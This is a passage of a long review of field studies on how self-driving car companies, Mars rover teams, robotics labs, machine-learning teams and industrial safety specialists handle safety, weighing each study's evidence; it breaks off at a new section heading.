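The Berlin crew could take the wheel when another driver waved, but a car with nobody at the wheel needs another way to handle such situations. Nissan hired social scientists to work on this problem at a Silicon Valley research centre it had opened in 2013. Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin (2016), who both worked there, describe this work in *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles*. Their fieldwork was mainly about people on the road, and they learned about the engineers by working with them.

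The group filmed junctions, interviewed passers-by and accompanied people walking or driving through cities. It found that drivers often broke rules to keep traffic moving, for instance by crossing a double yellow line to get round a car waiting to turn.

The engineers needed to predict what other road users would do, so they asked the social scientists for "state transition diagrams". These list the states a person can be in, such as "waiting" or "crossing the street", and what makes the person change from one to another. The social scientists found the diagrams very hard to produce. In one of their examples, two women step into the road as if to cross, then stop, look around and point. A waiting driver understands that they are working out where to go, and drives on. To draw the same conclusion, software would have to recognise that the women are together and discussing their route, which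 takes more than measuring each woman's position and speed separately.

One custom did fit the engineers' methods. At an American four-way stop, drivers are supposed to cross in order of arrival. Suppose a blue car arrived before a yellow one, but a red car crossing the intersection blocks only the blue car's path. The yellow car's driver may then go first, which the group called "piggybacking". The engineers were eager to program it because their software already represented the order of arrival and whether the path was clear.

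Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin chose piggybacking partly because it was easy to program, although other driving customs may matter more for safety. They present it as a way to improve traffic flow and report no test of its effect on collisions. A human driver can abandon the manoeuvre if the other driver looks confused or impatient. A self-driving car programmed to piggyback would do so wherever the software's conditions were met, including places where local drivers do not expect it.

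The group also wanted the car to negotiate with pedestrians, as drivers do with gestures and eye contact. The group proposed a strip of lights on the outside of the car and tested the idea in the office with a remote-controlled toy car. The car's sensors and software were far from capable of real negotiation, so the lights would only show what the car was about to do. Nissan put this "Intention Indicator" on a concept car at the Tokyo Motor Show in October 2015, which raised the group's standing in the company. But US rules did not allow coloured signal lights on the front of a vehicle, and nobody yet knew whether the lights would help pedestrians more than the car's own movement did.

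Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin admit that they struggled to influence the driving software directly. Engineers tended to treat their observations as "compelling yet rather irrelevant" unless someone turned them into diagrams. The admission is credible because it goes against their interest in presenting their group as a success. They attribute the difficulty partly to their own lack of training in formal models and to not knowing exactly which actions the software could recognise. Informal knowledge reached the software most easily when it fitted categories the engineers had already built, so the cases that fitted worst were the most likely to be left out.

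### What Cruise told the regulators

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had dealt with the authorities, and published the firm's report in January 2024. The lawyers found that Cruise's leaders had concentrated on correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first collision. In meetings, employees tried to show officials a video of the crash, sometimes over a poor internet connection, instead of telling them that the taxi had dragged the woman. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, a lack of coordination and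 an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead them.

Cruise paid for the report, so the report's criticism of the company's culture is more convincing than its conclusion about intent. In November 2024 Cruise admitted in an agreement with US prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash to influence a federal investigation. Like the Tempe investigation, the lawyers' report reconstructs one episode, so it cannot show how openly Cruise's engineers discussed less serious incidents among themselves.

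### Why companies keep crash data to themselves

Records of crashes and near-crashes are valuable because they show software failing in situations that test cars rarely encounter. Software trained on too few unusual scenes may miss most of the objects in them. In one test, object detectors scored 12.8% on a standard measure of how many objects they found. A company that learned of another company's crash could check whether its own software would fail in the same way.

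In *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked why companies rarely share crash data beyond what the law requires. In 2023 they interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations, for 50 to 90 minutes each. Half worked in the traditional car industry and half in specialised self-driving technology, and three had academic affiliations.

All the interviewees relied mainly on data from their own organisations. Some engineers could instruct cars remotely to record particular situations, such as vehicles overtaking in tunnels. They also collected notes from safety drivers, such as "uncomfortable side swerve", and simulated new versions of dangerous scenes. A safety driver's feeling that something was wrong could therefore become a record that colleagues could search for and reuse. The Berlin team, by contrast, shared much of this knowledge with one another as stories.

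The records mostly stayed inside the company. In Robohub's *Why companies don't share AV crash data and how they could*, Hauke Sandhaus says that everyone had "some niche, homegrown data set" and that the companies had surprisingly little knowledge in common. The interviewees recognised the obstacles to sharing cited in earlier research, such as privacy law, incompatible formats and the volume of data, but did not think they were decisive. They agreed that sharing would be useful, and some found it absurd that so many companies were sending test cars down the same streets to collect the same data.

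Sandhaus and colleagues give two main reasons why companies still do not share crash records. The first is that engineers have chosen, labelled and organised the records to improve a particular machine-learning system, so a competitor could learn from them how that system works. Preparing the records also takes a lot of work, and sharing them could cause political trouble even between departments of the same company. The second reason is that the interviewees regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. A company that discovers a rare danger can fix its own cars and gains nothing commercially by helping its rivals fix theirs.

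The laser physicists could question their rivals, but a car company may not know that another company has had an instructive near-crash. Compulsory reports solve only part of this problem. California requires companies to describe collisions on a form, but the Sandhaus study found that even the most comprehensive crash datasets lacked details such as the exact time, the speed at impact and information about the safety driver. Investigators needed much of that information to explain the death in Tempe.

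The researchers interviewed only twelve people, all reached through professional networks, so the sample cannot represent the whole industry. An interviewee also may not know why senior managers or lawyers refuse to share safety information. But the interviewees had little reason to invent a commercial motive for the refusal, since it does not flatter their employers.

Competing airlines share such information through standard formats and reporting systems that avoid punishing the people who report, which suggests that competitors can share it if the rules encourage it. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that car companies could start by sharing simulated versions of dangerous road situations, which would not reveal how their own software handles them. Universities could also hold data on the companies' behalf, or regulators could require more detailed reports. But rivals would still learn from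 the simulations which situations to prepare for, and the interviewees saw that knowledge as part of their advantage. Companies may therefore share little of it unless regulators make them.

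## Robot laboratories and Mars rover teams

The people who run Mars rovers have to judge in advance what the robot can safely do. A signal can take up to 20 minutes to arrive, so they can't step in when the rover makes a mistake, as a safety driver can in a self-driving car, and nobody can go there to free a stuck wheel. Roboticists in a laboratory can usually let a robot fail, reset it and try again.

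NASA landed two rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, on nearly opposite sides of Mars in January 2004. It planned for 90 Martian days of work, but Opportunity kept going until 2018. The sociologist Janet Vertesi spent two years with the team, from 2006 to 2008 according to New Books Network's *Janet Vertesi, Seeing like a Rover*. She published *Seeing Like a Rover* in 2015. William Clancey, a computer scientist at NASA, watched the science teams in 2004 and later interviewed six of the scientists. In *Mars Exploration Rover (MER)*, Clancey (2009) describes how working through a robot changed the scientists.

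Vertesi helped calibrate the rovers' images and sat in on planning meetings. But she is Canadian, and US arms-export rules barred her from watching the engineers who drove the rovers, as The New Inquiry's *Pushing Pixels* notes. Her study is therefore stronger on how scientists and engineers agreed on a plan than on how the drivers checked it.

### Acting out the robot

Engineers sent each rover a list of commands once every Martian day, and it carried them out on its own. The team learned what had happened only when the next data arrived. The engineers had to keep each rover out of loose soil, away from steep drops, and within narrow limits of temperature and battery charge.

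Team members worked out many of the rover's movements with their own bodies. Chiappe and Vervaeke (2021), in *Distributed Cognition and the Experience of Presence in the Mars Exploration Rover*, draw on both ethnographies and describe the gesture for the rover's arm, in which a scientist raised one upper arm to shoulder height, let the forearm hang with the fist pointing at the ground, and swung it only in the few directions the robot's joints allowed. A camera operator held her hands to her head to represent the two cameras and turned at the waist. Others used their feet to mime digging trenches with the wheels. Vertesi picked up the habit too. The Space Review's *Seeing Like A Rover* quotes her describing how she felt Spirit's stuck wheel and Opportunity's stiff shoulder joint as a kind of stiffness in her own body.

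At first the scientists used engineering diagrams to see what the rover could reach. One of them told Clancey that they gradually stopped, because "we began to gain a sense of the [rover's] body". This knowledge was tacit, but the gestures let colleagues see it, and team members noticed when somebody moved incorrectly. Roger Boisjoly could not rely on gestures when he tried to describe the burned booster parts by telephone.

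The team's physical sense of the rover is less help in judging the ground under it. In 2009, when the team had more than five years of practice, the rover Spirit broke through a crust into soft sand and never got out. Neither ethnographer counted how often this sense was right, so the studies show that people relied on it but not how reliable it was.

Drivers of the early rovers typed out individual commands. A driver quoted in Astronomy's *How Mars rover drivers navigate the Red Planet* says that they now point to spots on an image of the terrain, and the software writes the commands for them to review. Simulations have also improved. The same driver says that during the COVID-19 pandemic the team could not all "huddle around a computer". This would have made it harder to follow a colleague's gestures.

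### "Are you happy?"

The daily planning meeting began with a file called the skeleton. It listed the times when the rover had to recharge or contact Earth, and showed how much time was left for science. Groups of scientists then proposed observations and had to justify each one, and anyone could comment. At the end, the chair asked each group in turn whether it was "happy" with the plan. According to Massimo Mazzotti's review of Vertesi's book, the rover did not move until everyone had said yes, and there was a set way to proceed if somebody was not happy.

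The meeting was mainly for dividing up time and power, but it also worked as a safety check. Scientists wanted data, engineers wanted the rover to survive, and the plan needed agreement from both. Team members had to agree out loud, which made it harder to overlook somebody with doubts than in the Challenger teleconference, where silence had counted as agreement.

Clancey's interviews cover a decision that the Spirit rover team made mainly for safety. The rover had reached a small rock formation called Home Plate, and the team argued about which way to drive round it. The geologist James Rice pushed for the anticlockwise route, but winter was coming, and the solar-powered rover might have got stuck in shadow. The team chose the clockwise route. "If we don't get to safe haven, we're going to die," said his colleague Nathalie Cabrol, though she was frustrated at leaving some of the most interesting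 rocks in the area.

The vote of "happy" may not deserve all the credit. Everyone on the team expected to lose the rover eventually, and they called this threat "the sniper" who could strike at any time. Even a scientist who had won an argument would have had no more data if the rover was then lost. NASA's managers deciding whether to launch Challenger in 1986 had to choose between a definite delay and a danger that many of them doubted. Asking them all whether they were happy would not have changed that choice.

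Unanimity can also put pressure on people with doubts. Vertesi later compared two NASA missions under the pseudonyms "Paris" and "Helen". In an interview by Issar (2021), *Q&A with Janet Vertesi, Author of Shaping Science*, she says that Paris ran on consensus and that its leader once stopped a proposed vote because it might create factions. In slides published by the US National Academies, she quotes a Paris member saying of the negotiations that "it helps to sound enthusiastic". She also cites research showing that women and minorities do better in hierarchies than in flat organisations, where colleagues confuse merit with fitting in. A newcomer who does not fit in may find it hard to be the only person to object.

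Helen's members, by contrast, negotiated between largely independent groups and tried to be fair. One joked that they could at least make everyone "equally unhappy". Both teams kept their spacecraft working for years, so a team can do this without everyone's agreement.

Vertesi chose to study ordinary days rather than disputes, and The New Inquiry criticises her for saying too little about who was excluded from the consensus. It is also unclear from her study how often anyone withheld a "happy" because of a danger to the rover. She argues that the ritual reminded members that they were "all complicit in the day's activity plan". Shared responsibility may make people speak up, but it may also lead them to assume that somebody else has checked, as Scott Sagan warned about backups.

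### Deadlines on the newer rovers

NASA's later rovers, Curiosity and Perseverance, also need a new plan almost every day. Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, interviewed ten people who operated one or both. When time was short, the teams could not discuss every opinion thoroughly. Some members took on the job of acknowledging colleagues' views so that those colleagues would accept the decision and stay involved. This keeps a team together, but a person can feel heard when nobody has looked into the problem they raised.

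The same interviews showed how much the teams depended on go-betweens, who explained the scientists' wishes to the engineers and the engineers' limits to the scientists. NASA created some of these roles months after operations began, when the need became obvious. The researchers wanted to know how future rovers could do more of their own planning, but found it hard to get operators to spell out what they intended. Much of a plan's purpose emerged in conversation, and someone would have to state it explicitly for software to use it.

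Some of the same researchers then watched the Perseverance team for five Martian days. In *Soft Skills for Hard Missions*, Chan, Kim and colleagues (2026) logged 1,085 behaviours by about 45 people, discarded almost half as irrelevant and sorted the other 585 into categories. The largest category, at 39%, was keeping the group on course to meet its deadline. It included pointing out constraints and narrowing options, but also asking for confirmation that somebody had made a change correctly. Helping scientists and engineers understand each other made up 23%.

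The paper came out in July 2026, but the observations date from about two years after Perseverance started work in 2021. The researchers did not test whether any of this behaviour led to better or safer plans.

### Living by the Martian day

For the first 90 Martian days of their missions, the Spirit and Opportunity teams worked by Martian clocks so that they could plan while the rovers were shut down for the night. A Martian day lasts about 24 hours and 40 minutes, so a shift that started at 8 am one day started at 8:40 the next, and at 8 pm about 18 days later. Over the 90 days, working hours moved around the clock two and a half times.

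Zara Mirmalek, a member of the mission team, studied this arrangement and argues in *Making Time on Mars* (2020) that organisations are wrong to treat the link between clock time and work as fixed. According to a summary by the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society (2020), she found breakdowns in technology and communication, informal workarounds, and extra work to support equipment that was supposed to support the team. To help the team keep Martian time, a local watchmaker slowed down wristwatches, and Clancey describes scientists meeting behind heavy black shades on a bright February afternoon.

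The two rovers also kept different hours because they were on opposite sides of the planet. *Mirmalek on Martian timekeeping*, a message to a mailing list about time-zone data, mentions the possibility of "Mars lag" when someone switched between rovers. Chiappe and Vervaeke call the routine gruelling.

Everyone on the mission worked to this timetable, yet the strain could easily seem a personal matter. Mirmalek links people's experience of Mars time to their professional identity. Clancey's interviewees called the mission a dream come true or compared their work to a religious calling, and Cabrol remembered coming in hours before her shift to see new data arrive. Vertesi told Issar that planetary scientists did not simply go home at the end of the day, and that some had tattoos of their spacecraft. The rover driver Scott Maxwell was too excited to sleep after his first drive, according to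 Popular Science's *Riding Along With the Mars Rover Drivers* (2012). In such a group, colleagues could take exhaustion as a sign of devotion, and anyone who complained might seem less committed, so managers would hear little about a problem their own timetable had caused.

Fatigue mattered for safety on the Mars rover teams because nobody could step in if a tired engineer sent a bad command. Both rovers survived the planned 90 days, though constant checking in meetings may have made up for some of the lost sleep.

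### Robots within reach

When a robot falls over in a laboratory, its makers may lose only a few minutes, and letting it fail is often the fastest way to improve it. But they can also restart it, move an obstacle or nudge an arm without writing anything down, and they may do this so often that they no longer notice it. A rover team that wants to help its robot has to put the help into a plan, discuss it and send it as commands, which leaves a record.

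A demonstration can hide from its audience how much a robot relies on human help. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman gives an example in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007). In videos, Kismet, a robot head built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), seemed to respond to people with emotion. Suchman's own meeting with it went much less well. She concluded that the performance in the videos depended partly on Kismet's designer, Cynthia Breazeal, who had worked with the robot for years and knew how to read it. The journalist in the Berlin test car could see Michael take the wheel, but someone watching a finished video cannot see the failed attempts or how much the robot depends on one person's skill.

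Kathleen Richardson did fieldwork in MIT's robotics laboratories for *An Anthropology of Robots and AI* (2015). She examines the ideas that go into robots, including ideas from fiction, and how people came to imagine robots as companions rather than workers. The book helps explain what robot makers hope for, but it is not about how they test for danger.

The European project REELER (Responsible Ethical Learning with Robotics) looked at who robot makers think about when they design. Its partners were universities in Denmark, Germany and Britain, and an Italian company. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, they conducted 160 interviews with robot makers and people affected by robots, across different countries, types of robot, industries and sources of funding. The project also used ethnographic methods.

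REELER concluded that designers' idea of a "user" was too narrow. In CORDIS's *Analysing impact of robotics on daily working life*, the project's leader, Cathrine Hasse, says the term should include everyone whose everyday work is affected. A hospital delivery robot, for example, affects the cleaners who share its corridors as well as the nurses who send for it. A designer who consults only the nurses may never learn that the robot blocks a cleaner's way. The project proposed a new profession of "alignment experts" to bring affected people's knowledge to the engineers. These experts would play the same role for outsiders as the go-betweens on the rover teams play for scientists, but would have less influence unless companies had to listen to them.

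"Safe" can also mean different things to the people who make a robot and those who work beside it. *Stakeholders' perspectives on safety-related human–robot collaborative scenarios*, which used a questionnaire and interviews in manufacturing, warns that people often believe collaborative robots are inherently safe and so underestimate the protection they need. These robots share a workspace with people and may stop when they touch someone, but stopping on contact offers little protection if the robot is holding a knife. The arm's designer may not know what a factory will attach to it.

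## Machine-learning and data science teams

A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from examples. Engineers collect training data, such as thousands of labelled photographs of streets, and a program adjusts the model's numbers until its outputs match the labels. The medical-device developers in Denmark could link a requirement to particular lines of code and then to a test, but no line of code in a trained model corresponds to recognising a pedestrian. Engineers have to get the behaviour they want largely by choosing the right data.

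Requirements for data are hard to write. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning for critical uses, mainly in cars and telecommunications. One team was required to collect data "under varying weather conditions", but the developer wondered what that meant. Another interviewee asked how many of the pictures should show darkness, rain or snow. Six of the ten said they had no proper requirements for how varied or complete the data should be. Some teams selected data by habits that nobody had properly documented, so an auditor would have had nothing to check.

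ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, gives guidance on how many hardware faults per hour are acceptable. For software it prescribes a development process instead, and interviewees said it did not cover whether training data were representative. They also could not trace how a fault spreads between components, because they saw only the model's inputs and outputs. In one case this was because the supplier would not reveal the details.

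Companies often responded by adding a monitor, a separate program that checks the model while it runs. One interviewee objected that this moved safety from the model to the monitor, when it should depend on both. Interviewees also did not know what confidence threshold should determine when the monitor steps in. A monitor also takes up scarce computing power in a car and may reject some correct detections.

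Without clear requirements, teams tend to rely on a test score. They set aside some of the labelled examples and count how often the model gets them right. A high score is good evidence that the model can handle examples like the ones they collected. If those include no photos of streets at dusk, the score doesn't measure how well the model handles such scenes.

### Negotiating over numbers

Most researchers have only asked machine-learning teams about their work. Passi and Jackson (2018), in *Trust in Data Science*, also observed a team at work. From June to November 2017, Samir Passi worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company they call DeepNetwork, on a team of eight to eleven people, including him. The researchers conducted more than 50 interviews and wrote over 400 pages of field notes. Nobody's safety depended on the two projects they describe, but the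 team made the kinds of decisions about data and scores that a safety team would also have to make.

In one project, two data scientists tried to predict which customers of a subsidiary would cancel their subscriptions. Only about 30% of the customers whom the better model marked as likely to leave did so. A business analyst had expected 80% or 90%, and the director of data science was disappointed. The scores did not improve, but the team's disappointment faded. Its members argued that customers leave for reasons that databases don't record, and that a few correct predictions were better than none. They replaced the yes-or-no labels with a list of customers ranked by risk, which the director said openly would "deemphasize the 30%".

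The "better than nothing" argument was partly sound. If 5% of all customers leave in a given period, a list on which 30% leave is six times better than picking names at random, and a company loses little by phoning a customer who was going to stay. But the argument is much weaker when people would use the model in place of another check.

The business analysts called the results useful within minutes because the list of factors that had most influenced the model matched what they already believed. When one of them asked why an expected factor was missing from the top ten, the project manager replied that the business might already be dealing with it so well that it no longer predicted cancellations. This was possible, but if a missing factor did not count against the model, the list could hardly have exposed a bad model. The analysts also agreed to a better test, a pilot to see whether the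 predictions reduced cancellations.

The second project concerned car loans for people with poor credit. A subsidiary sold applicants' details to lenders and dealers, and wanted to know in advance which applicants the buyers would accept. Max, a data scientist, noticed that more than 50,000 applicants earned over $5,000 a month and suspected errors in the data. The director told him not to "fix" anything, and the chief technology officer explained that people with good salaries can still have debts or a bankruptcy. The conversation probably kept the team from removing genuine records.

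Credit scores were available for only about 100,000 of the million or so applicants. They came as ranges, and different suppliers divided the ranges differently. The business side said it only mattered whether a score was above 500, so Max only had to sort people into two groups. But many applicants were in the range from 476 to 525 and could belong to either group. Max tried several solutions, each of which made the model less accurate, and then deleted everyone in that range. Of the applicants the model then placed above 500, 76% had scores above 500.

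Max admitted that this was imperfect. The 76% figure excluded the applicants who were hardest to classify, though they would presumably keep applying for loans. A pedestrian detector's score would similarly improve if its makers removed the pictures taken at dusk. The business team did not trust the model enough even to pilot it, though mainly because nobody could explain its decisions. A researcher who asked only about results might have heard the 76% figure without learning what Max had deleted to get it.

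DeepNetwork put much more emphasis on documenting code than on recording why its data scientists had removed data or chosen a particular model. The researchers tried to change this by starting such records themselves. Staff also judged results partly by who had produced them, and business teams placed more trust in those from senior analysts and scientists. Passi and Jackson chose the two projects to illustrate these tensions. They may have underestimated the disagreement, because business staff were reluctant to criticise the data scientists in front of Passi, who worked as a data scientist there.

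### Data faults that appear late

Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, studied projects in which mistakes could harm people or other living things, such as detecting cancer, detecting landslides and protecting wildlife from poachers. They interviewed 53 practitioners between May and July 2020, of whom 23 worked in or on India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. The pandemic prevented the researchers from watching the practitioners at work.

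The study uses the term "data cascade" for a data problem that causes further and often worse problems later. Of the 53 practitioners, 49 (92%) described at least one and 24 (45%) described two or more. The table shows the four main causes, with an example of each. Some practitioners are in more than one row.

| Cause | Practitioners | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The physical world changed, or was messier than the training data | 54.7% | Weather moved traffic cameras slightly, and the model failed to detect violations |
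| Developers knew too little about the subject | 43.4% | A model predicted the wrong poaching sites because its data left out most attacks |
| The people collecting data had other priorities | 32.1% | A GPS app recorded positions every hour instead of every five minutes |
| Organisations documented their data poorly | 20.8% | A robotics team lost four months of medical data after collaborators changed how it was organised |

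These figures are counts of people who remembered a problem, so they do not measure how often projects fail. The researchers also recruited some participants through their own contacts.

Faults caused by the physical world took up to two or three years to appear, almost always after the model was in use. Tests missed them when the test data were as clean as the training data. For example, some models for detecting eye disease were trained on clean images and failed in use when images had small specks of dust on them.

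The practitioners knew that data quality mattered, but had little time or reward for working on it. Publications and jobs went to people who built new models, while clients and investors were reluctant to pay for careful data collection. Deadlines also hindered data work, and some teams artificially improved their models' performance for client demonstrations.

The people who collected the data often had even less reason to take care. One community health worker in India earned 3,000 rupees a month regardless of the data's quality, and eventually lost motivation. In a few projects, field workers made up data. Better practice could be as simple as keeping detailed notes. One team studying marine life recorded even the time of a lunch break, and this later saved a large part of a dataset from a rarely studied stretch of ocean.

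### Quick fixes for models in use

*Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) mainly examines what happens after a model goes into use. In 2021 and 2022, the researchers interviewed 18 engineers for 45 to 75 minutes each, in fields ranging from self-driving cars to banking. They call the interviews "ethnographic" because of the type of questions they asked, but they did not watch anyone work.

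One engineer maintained a chatbot that suggested replies for customer support. If a customer asked when a business was open, the model might invent a time. The team found it easier to add a filter that blocked any reply containing a time than to retrain the model to answer correctly, and ended up with "a lot of filters". Like the wrappers at the telecommunications company, each filter solved the immediate problem without fixing its cause. Other teams switched to an older or simpler model when the current one failed.

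Many teams also retrained their models regularly on fresh data. None of the engineers reported a scientific way of deciding how often. In one case training took three or four hours, so the team started each round when the last one finished. Frequent retraining helped with slow changes in the data, but not with corrupted data.

Engineers set up automatic alerts to catch bad data, then learned to ignore most of them. False alarms are hard to avoid when a system checks many things. If a team monitors 100 independent measurements, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm on a given day, there is about a 63% chance of at least one that day. One engineer estimated that 90% of alerts did not need immediate action. Engineers needed experience to recognize the ones that did, so one company had newcomers learn by working on-duty shifts alongside a colleague. It also built a tool that showed the engineer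 on duty how often people had ignored each alert. This saves time if the alert is harmless, but if colleagues were wrong to ignore it, the engineer may repeat their mistake.

Many faults triggered no alert. One engineer who worked on self-driving cars remembered a change that had reversed the correct answers in the training data. A colleague noticed it while reading the code. The engineer could not think of any other way they would have found it, because it would only have made the model slightly less accurate. But others saw little value in code review. One said it was "just really not worth the effort", and some model developers skipped such practices because they slowed down experiments.

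Engineers never wrote down some of what they knew about these systems, especially when they changed something quickly to fix a bug. They set limits for acceptable data by hand, and the people who knew the right limits eventually left. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024), a later article on the same 18 interviews, lists muted alerts as a bad habit and poor documentation as a source of confusion. It adds detail but does not independently confirm the earlier findings.

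Some of the engineers first ran a new model in "shadow mode", where it made predictions on live data that users did not see, and then released it to a small share of users. Many also turned failures they had seen in use into new test cases. At the space research centre, by contrast, lessons from failures mostly stayed with individual engineers. A manager working on self-driving cars said that an average score was not enough, and that the team tested situations such as roundabouts, cyclists and pedestrians separately. The companies had ways to learn from failures they noticed, but were more likely to miss small or delayed ones. One engineer in finance, for instance, had to wait at least two weeks to find out whether a prediction was right.

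### Borrowing hazard analysis from older industries

In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues asked machine-learning practitioners about two hazard analysis methods that older industries use.

Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) takes a system apart. Analysts list what each part should do and how it could fail. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it would be, how likely it is and how hard it would be to detect, and multiply the scores:

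risk priority number = severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection

Suppose a team gives a chatbot's invented opening hours scores of 3, 6 and 5, which makes 90. If it gives dangerous medical advice 10, 2 and 8, the result is 160, so the team should deal with the advice first even though it is less likely. (Rismani and colleagues describe the detection scale the other way round, but then the failures that are easiest to catch would rank as the riskiest.)

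System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the losses to be prevented, such as a death. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. They ask how each control action could be unsafe, for example if it were wrong, late or missing, and what might cause this. For Uber's test car, the diagram could have included the operators' managers and the video that those managers rarely watched. An FMEA of the car's components could easily have missed this lapse in supervision, because it could happen without any component breaking.

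The researchers interviewed 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022. All had assessed the social and ethical risks of machine learning, but only two were engineers. The rest did research, managed products and programmes, or advised other teams, some of them as ethics staff. The interviewees heard a five-minute introduction to each of the two methods, with a car tyre and a surgical technique as examples, and discussed each for about ten minutes. Their answers are therefore first impressions, and nobody tried either method on a real project.

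The interviewees liked having clear steps, because their existing assessments varied from product to product. Some thought FMEA would improve the exercises they already used to imagine what might go wrong. They liked STPA because it starts with the people who could be harmed and covers how those people interact with the technology.

They also saw technical problems, because a large model is hard to divide into parts with separate functions and a general-purpose model has no single use to analyse. They could not estimate likelihoods well either. One researcher said that for some future risks "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely". In the medical-advice example, changing the likelihood score from 1 to 9 would raise the result from 80 to 720, so the ranking could depend almost entirely on a guess.

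Company incentives were another obstacle. Product teams got credit for launching products, and the people who found a risk often had no power to make anyone fix it. Some companies let teams choose whether to have an ethics review. A product manager said the two methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". The interviewees wanted evidence that STPA worked before they invested in it. The eight practitioners interviewed for *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* had raised similar difficulties, including the pace of the industry and a lack of incentives.

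The makers of medical devices and aircraft systems had similar deadlines, but regulators or certifiers could keep their products off the market. Better versions of FMEA and STPA would solve some of the technical problems but would not give a product team a reason to delay a launch. Both methods also assume that the system is worth building. As Rismani and colleagues point out, the methods could make software that classifies people by gender slightly safer, but could not settle whether anyone should automate that classification.

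### Newer teams and other companies' models

The studies above describe teams before 2023, when many still trained their own models for one task. *Exploring Collaboration and Communication Challenges in ML Engineering Teams* (Azamnouri, Haug and colleagues, 2026) found some of the same difficulties in interviews with 12 practitioners at a global semiconductor company, where data scientists work with physicists and hardware specialists on tasks such as finding defects. It identifies 16 recurring collaboration problems, the most critical being unclear roles and responsibilities. The teams also faced rigid deadlines and strict rules on access to data, and making one product could take weeks or months, so they often had few examples to learn from. Deploying a model involved negotiation between several groups, much as it had at DeepNetwork. The evidence comes from one company and concerns collaboration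 more than safety.

Many developers now adapt models that other organisations have trained. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) analysed interviews with 16 such developers and a survey of 86 people, and compared their concerns with 874 incidents from a public database. Only two of the interviewees worked on safety-critical systems.

Thirteen of the 16 developers interviewed mentioned harmful, biased or inappropriate output, and 14 described testing their models for failures, though some only tried a few questions chosen at random. "There is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough," one said. Few described checks before they chose a model. Five looked for information about the model itself, and three examined what was in the data. In the survey, however, 96% of respondents rated checking the original training data as very or extremely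 important. The interviewees and survey respondents were different people, so the gap only suggests that some developers skip checks they consider important.

Half of the 874 incidents involved unreliable models, and 31% involved irresponsible or unintended use, which survey respondents had rated the least important of eight concerns. The database depends on public reports, so it cannot show how often models fail, and it probably misses many faults in training data because users do not see them.

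Survey respondents agreed most strongly that a lack of staff and poor documentation made failures harder to prevent, and 74% said the same about a lack of money and time. Max could look at the loan data, but these developers often know little about the original training data beyond what the supplier has published, so documentation matters more to them. Some looked only at the supplier's name. One developer said that many people chose models from Meta, and that with these "you don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". Developers who rely on a company's reputation assume that someone there has already done the checks they skip.

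## Safety and ethics specialists inside companies

At a large company, a separate group of safety or ethics specialists may check models for possible harm. They can work full time on questions that engineers have to fit in between deadlines, but other people usually decide what the company builds and when to release it.

### Safety work and the safety of work

Industrial companies employed safety specialists long before technology companies hired ethics staff. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) is based on monthly interviews with 12 middle- and senior-level safety professionals over six months, and on more than 240 hours of observation by a researcher embedded in the workplace.

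The study divides safety tasks into four kinds. Administrative work maintains rules and records, social work keeps people committed to safety, demonstrated work shows others that the company is managing its risks, and physical work changes the workplace. The specialists concentrated on the first three, and Provan and colleagues report finding no work aimed at reducing the risks to workers. The specialists often could not say what a task was meant to achieve, and line managers' objectives took priority over the specialists' advice.

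Rae and Provan (2019) had already proposed a distinction that helps explain these findings. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, they distinguish between what people do in the name of safety (safety work) and whether anyone is in less danger (the safety of work).

Suppose a warehouse floor has a hole in it. A safety specialist enters the hole in the risk register, briefs the staff and records that everyone attended. All of this is safety work, but if the staff already knew about the hole and nobody covers it, they are in about as much danger as before. A carpenter who boards over the hole because trolleys keep getting stuck makes the warehouse safer without doing safety work.

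Companies confuse safety activity with actual safety partly because safety is hard to measure. A site that averages one serious injury every two years has about a 61% chance of getting through a year without any. Halving the risk raises that chance only to 78%, so one year without a serious injury is weak evidence that a safety programme works. Attendance at briefings is much easier to count, and Rae and Provan argue that such evidence of activity replaces evidence about danger.

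Provan, Woods and colleagues say in *Safety II professionals* (2020) that there is no compelling evidence that safety professionals improve their organisations' safety. They may have no effect, or one that nobody has managed to measure. Rae, Provan and colleagues make a similar complaint about safety cases in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (2020). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators in aviation, rail and nuclear power rely on safety cases, but after 20 years of academic discussion there was almost no research on whether they made systems safer.

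For *Benefactor or burden* (2018), Provan, Dekker and Rae interviewed 13 senior safety specialists at an energy company, who described contradictory roles. The specialists had moral reasons for doing the job but found that safety bureaucracy got in the way. They were also confused about which decisions were theirs and which belonged to line managers. Safety staff in construction also usually lack formal authority and have to rely on influence, according to RMIT's *The role of the health and safety professional in the construction industry*.

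All these people worked on protecting staff from injury at work and did not design products, so their experience is only indirect evidence about specialists who review software. They had one advantage over ethics staff, since everyone at an energy company agrees that injuries are bad.

### Ethics owners

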